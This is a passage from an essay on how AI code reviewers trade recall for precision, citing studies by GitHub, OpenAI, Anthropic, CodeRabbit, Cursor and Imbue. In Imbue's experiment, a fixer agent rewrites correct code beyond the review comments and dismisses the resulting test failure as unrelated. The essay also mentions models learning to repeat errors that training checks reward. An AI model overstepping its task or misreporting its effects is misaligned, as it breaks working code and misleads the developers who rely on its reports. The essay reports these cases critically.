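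Other products choose comments that developers are likely to act on. Atlassian uses a model that predicts whether the author will change the code after reading a comment. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes the policy as "Silence is better than noise", and reports that its reviewer comments in 71% of reviews and writes nothing in the rest. GitHub also found that earlier versions unintentionally left out findings, because they wrote up their results only at the end of a review and often "forgot" what they had discovered early on. The current version records issues as it reads.

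### OpenAI's choice of precision over recall

Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall in OpenAI's Codex reviewer to keep developers' trust. They plotted recall against precision for guidelines ranging from strict to permissive, and stricter guidelines gave higher precision and lower recall. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole codebase, did better on both than GPT-5. Changing only the guidelines can change a model's recall, so low recall under strict guidelines doesn't show that the model is unable to find the other bugs. The curve doesn't distinguish bugs the model detected but left out from bugs it didn't look for.

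The precision figures depend on people's judgements of the comments, which are often hard to make. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Trębacz had dismissed some comments on their own old code, and realised only after an hour's work that Codex was right.

The team also tested how recall depends on the amount of thinking. They measured how many issues GPT-5.1-Codex found again out of those that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the severe issues, and more thinking mostly reduced false alarms. Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by humans, and it fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer did less thinking. The reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model,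 so they may have the same blind spots.

The test included only issues that an earlier reviewer had found, so it probably left out bugs that only a longer search would reveal. The result therefore doesn't show that extra thinking adds little recall in general. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't assess new findings without more human checking.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Within OpenAI's own workflow, authors change the code after 52.7% of comments.

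OpenAI prefers over-sensitive checks while it trains models to write code, since a model may be rewarded for a missed error and learn to repeat it. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended and loses developers' trust when it guesses wrong. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model trained too hard to pass an automated check may start to write overly cautious code.

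### What a default prompt leaves out

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a product's default instructions reduce recall. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they tested GitHub's Copilot CLI. They compared its default review prompt, which encourages the model to report only important findings, with one that asked for a comprehensive list ranked by severity.

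The test used 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with one bug that developers had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were discovered only later. The table covers the bugs discovered later and counts a bug as found if it was among the first ten findings.

| Model | Recall, default | Recall, comprehensive | Average findings | Input tokens (millions) |
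|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.6% | 70.2% | 6.8 → 10.8 | 3.37 → 3.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.8% | 57.8% | 3.6 → 5.4 | 1.64 → 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.6% | 55.6% | 2.7 → 4.0 | 2.17 → 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.8% | 55.2% | 2.8 → 5.0 | 1.66 → 1.72 |

Three of the models found six to seven percentage points more of the bugs with the comprehensive prompt. The two GPT models read less text than before, so more reading can't explain their gains. They probably reported more of the bugs they had detected, but they also wrote more text, some of which may have been extra reasoning.

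Opus 5 gained very little. It already wrote almost seven findings under the default prompt, so it doesn't seem to have followed that prompt very strictly. We would have expected a larger effect, because Anthropic warns that its newer models follow conservative instructions closely.

When the models missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across reviews by six leading models, the model opened the faulty file in 95.6% of cases, reported some finding about it in 80.2% and named the bug in 56.2%. In roughly a quarter of reviews, then, the model commented on the right file but didn't identify the known bug.

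### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's reviewer makes more of its selection visible. It searches with several agents, then checks, deduplicates and ranks their findings. It labels each finding as important, a nitpick or a bug that predates the change. By default it looks for bugs that would break production and ignores formatting and missing tests.

Anthropic's sample policy for customers reserves "important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or prevent a team from undoing a release. It limits the reviewer to five nitpicks per review, with the rest given only as a count in the summary. If the reviewer found 2 important bugs and 12 nitpicks, it would post 7 comments and add "plus 7 similar items". The developer would see half of the findings but know that there were 14.

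The count is useful only if the labels are right. If one of the seven unposted items is a serious bug mislabelled as a nitpick, the developer has little reason to ask about it. Bianchi and colleagues' checker often made this kind of labelling mistake.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. Precision may still have been below 99%, because developers can ignore a false finding without marking it.

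Changes of more than 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, and those under 50 lines averaged 0.5. That is fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may have missed more in them, as critics did in several of the experiments.

### Disclosed and silent filtering

A reviewer discloses its filtering when readers can tell that it left something out, as with the count of extra nitpicks. Grouping can work in a similar way. GitHub (2026) describes a reviewer that suggests a better variable name once instead of at every occurrence. Readers lose little if the comment makes clear that it applies to the other occurrences.

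A silently filtered review looks the same as a complete one. A developer who received two comments from the launch version of Bugbot couldn't tell whether it had found two bugs or six. Anthropic's sample policy also contains silent rules. For example, the reviewer must not report anything in generated files, and the review needn't mention this. But the rule is in a file that the team can read, so they can find out what the reviewer skips.

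Bugbot users report in *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, another thread on Cursor's forum, that after they fixed the bugs it found and resubmitted the code, they got comments on other bugs that had been there from the start. One user went through three rounds in 45 minutes and began to doubt that the tool saved any work. Someone replied that this is a known issue, in which Bugbot finds only some of the problems in a single run.

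If a bug appears only in the second review, the reviewer may have failed to detect it in the first, or a filter may have removed it. Under the launch version's rule, a bug found by one pass in the first review and two passes in the second would be reported only in the second. The developer would see the same result in either case, although a missed bug calls for a better search and a filtered one calls for a looser filter.

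A reviewer can report only the flaws it detected. When it writes "Plus 7 similar items", the developer learns of seven flaws but can't rule out an eighth that the reviewer missed. Similarly, when it reports no issues, the code may still contain flaws it didn't detect.

A team that reads only the verdict can also miss a flaw that the reviewer reported. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review patches that passed a benchmark's tests but were wrong by a stricter standard. In 111 of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong patch, the model had named the defect in its comments. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because the stricter tests often checked for behaviour that the original request may not have required. But a system that merges every approved patch would merge the defects named in those reviews.

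### Confident comments and all comments

CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026), a vendor's own test, measures recall in two ways. The first is the share of known bugs caught by confident comments that ask the developer to act. The second also counts bugs caught only by low-confidence comments, nitpicks or comments outside the changed lines.

If confident comments catch 55 of 100 known bugs and the other comments catch 10 more, recall is 0.55 for a developer who reads only the confident comments and 0.65 for one who reads them all. The model reported those 10 additional bugs, but under labels that encourage people to skip them.

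CodeRabbit used about 100 error patterns from real open-source projects and ran each configuration three times. It had already verified and filtered all the comments.

| Reviewer | Bugs caught by confident comments | Precision, confident comments | Precision, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort tested | 55.2% | 39.3% | 28.6% |
| CodeRabbit's usual mix of models | 61.1% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

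Opus 5's confident comments were more precise but caught fewer bugs, and it wrote about four times as many nitpicks. When CodeRabbit counted every comment, the Opus 5 configuration with the default, medium effort caught the most bugs. It also had the lowest precision, 26.4%. A team that hid everything except confident comments would therefore lose some of the bugs that this configuration had found. (All of these precision figures may be too low, because they count only comments that match the known bug.)

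CodeRabbit sells a reviewer that combines several models, and it recommends Opus 5 as one of them. Yang and colleagues found that Opus 5 caught far more bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol, but CodeRabbit ranks Sol higher, reporting 69.7% for Sol and 55.2% for Opus 5. CodeRabbit warns against close comparisons between its own tests because the prompts, bugs and filters changed. These differences may affect what a developer sees as much as the choice of model does.

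### Reviews that made correct code worse

The usual argument for filtering is that false findings waste developers' time, but when another AI agent acts on the review, even true findings can do harm. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote a bug fix, a reviewer agent commented on it, and a fixer agent responded to the comments.

Imbue ran the reviewer and fixer on 15 tasks where the code already passed all the tests. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and two were about real errors or possible edge cases. After the fixer dealt with the issues, the code for one task failed tests it had passed before.

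In another example, the reviewer asked only for tests of some code that reads colour values. The fixer added them, but also rewrote rounding code that was already correct. One test then failed, and the fixer dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

In one task, longer review comments led a Claude Sonnet fixer to change more code and fail more tests. Imbue gave the fixer three findings in either short or full form. With the short comments, it changed four lines of source code and the solution still passed 16 of 17 tests. With the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files and the solution passed only eight tests. A Claude Opus fixer generally made much smaller changes with either form.

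This is only modest evidence against reporting more. The sample is small, with one regression in 15 tasks, and the average score didn't change significantly in the wider experiment. In one task, the review led every version of the fixer to repair a real error. Imbue blames the fixer's tendency to go beyond the comments. Telling the fixer to skip fixes it wasn't confident about eliminated the worst regressions without requiring the reviewer to leave anything out.

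The experiment complicates the reporting threshold, which treats a correct finding as a benefit. A correct request for more tests can do more harm than good if it leads an agent to break working code.

### What acceptance rates measure

Companies mostly judge deployed reviewers by whether developers act on their comments. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, compares six products by the share of their comments that developers addressed before merging the code, as judged by a model. Bugbot, made by Zhao's company, scored 78%, CodeRabbit 49%, Codex 45% and Gemini Code Assist 31%. The products reviewed different sets of projects, so the comparison is rough.

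Zhao treats the comments that developers didn't address as false positives. Some of these comments will have been correct, but about flaws that were too minor to fix or that the developer planned to fix later. A code change doesn't prove that a comment was right, either. Atlassian's measure counts any later change to the commented line, whatever the reason.

Even a perfect acceptance rate doesn't measure recall, because it is a share of comments, not of bugs. Suppose a program has 10 bugs. One reviewer makes 4 comments, of which developers accept 3, and another makes 12, of which they accept 6. If each accepted comment describes a different real bug, the first reviewer has an acceptance rate of 75% and a recall of 30%, while the second has an acceptance rate of 50% and a recall of 60%. The second reviewer looks worse by acceptance rate, although it finds twice as many bugs.

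Companies also use acceptance to adjust their reviewers and select comments. Cursor tested changes to Bugbot and released those that raised the resolution rate, and Atlassian's ranker selects comments by their predicted chance of leading to a code change. This could push reviewers towards flaws that are easy to confirm. A developer with less time than Trębacz might have dismissed the comment that took an hour to verify, and a subtle, correct finding would then have been counted as a failure. Trębacz warns in the talk that relying on such metrics could favour what is measurable over the worst cases.

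Bugbot also learns from issues that it missed but human reviewers raised. This gives it information about its omissions, but only the ones people notice.

Bugs that surface later are better evidence of what reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer cases where merged code needed a bug fix afterwards, but give no figure. A course by Anthropic advises teams to compare the defects they catch before merging with those that reach users. A team that catches 40 defects and sees another 10 surface in use appears to have caught 80%, but if 30 more are still hidden, it has caught only 50%. Paina and colleagues' estimates suggest that bugs can go on surfacing for years, so a team that calculates its recall after a few months will probably overestimate it.
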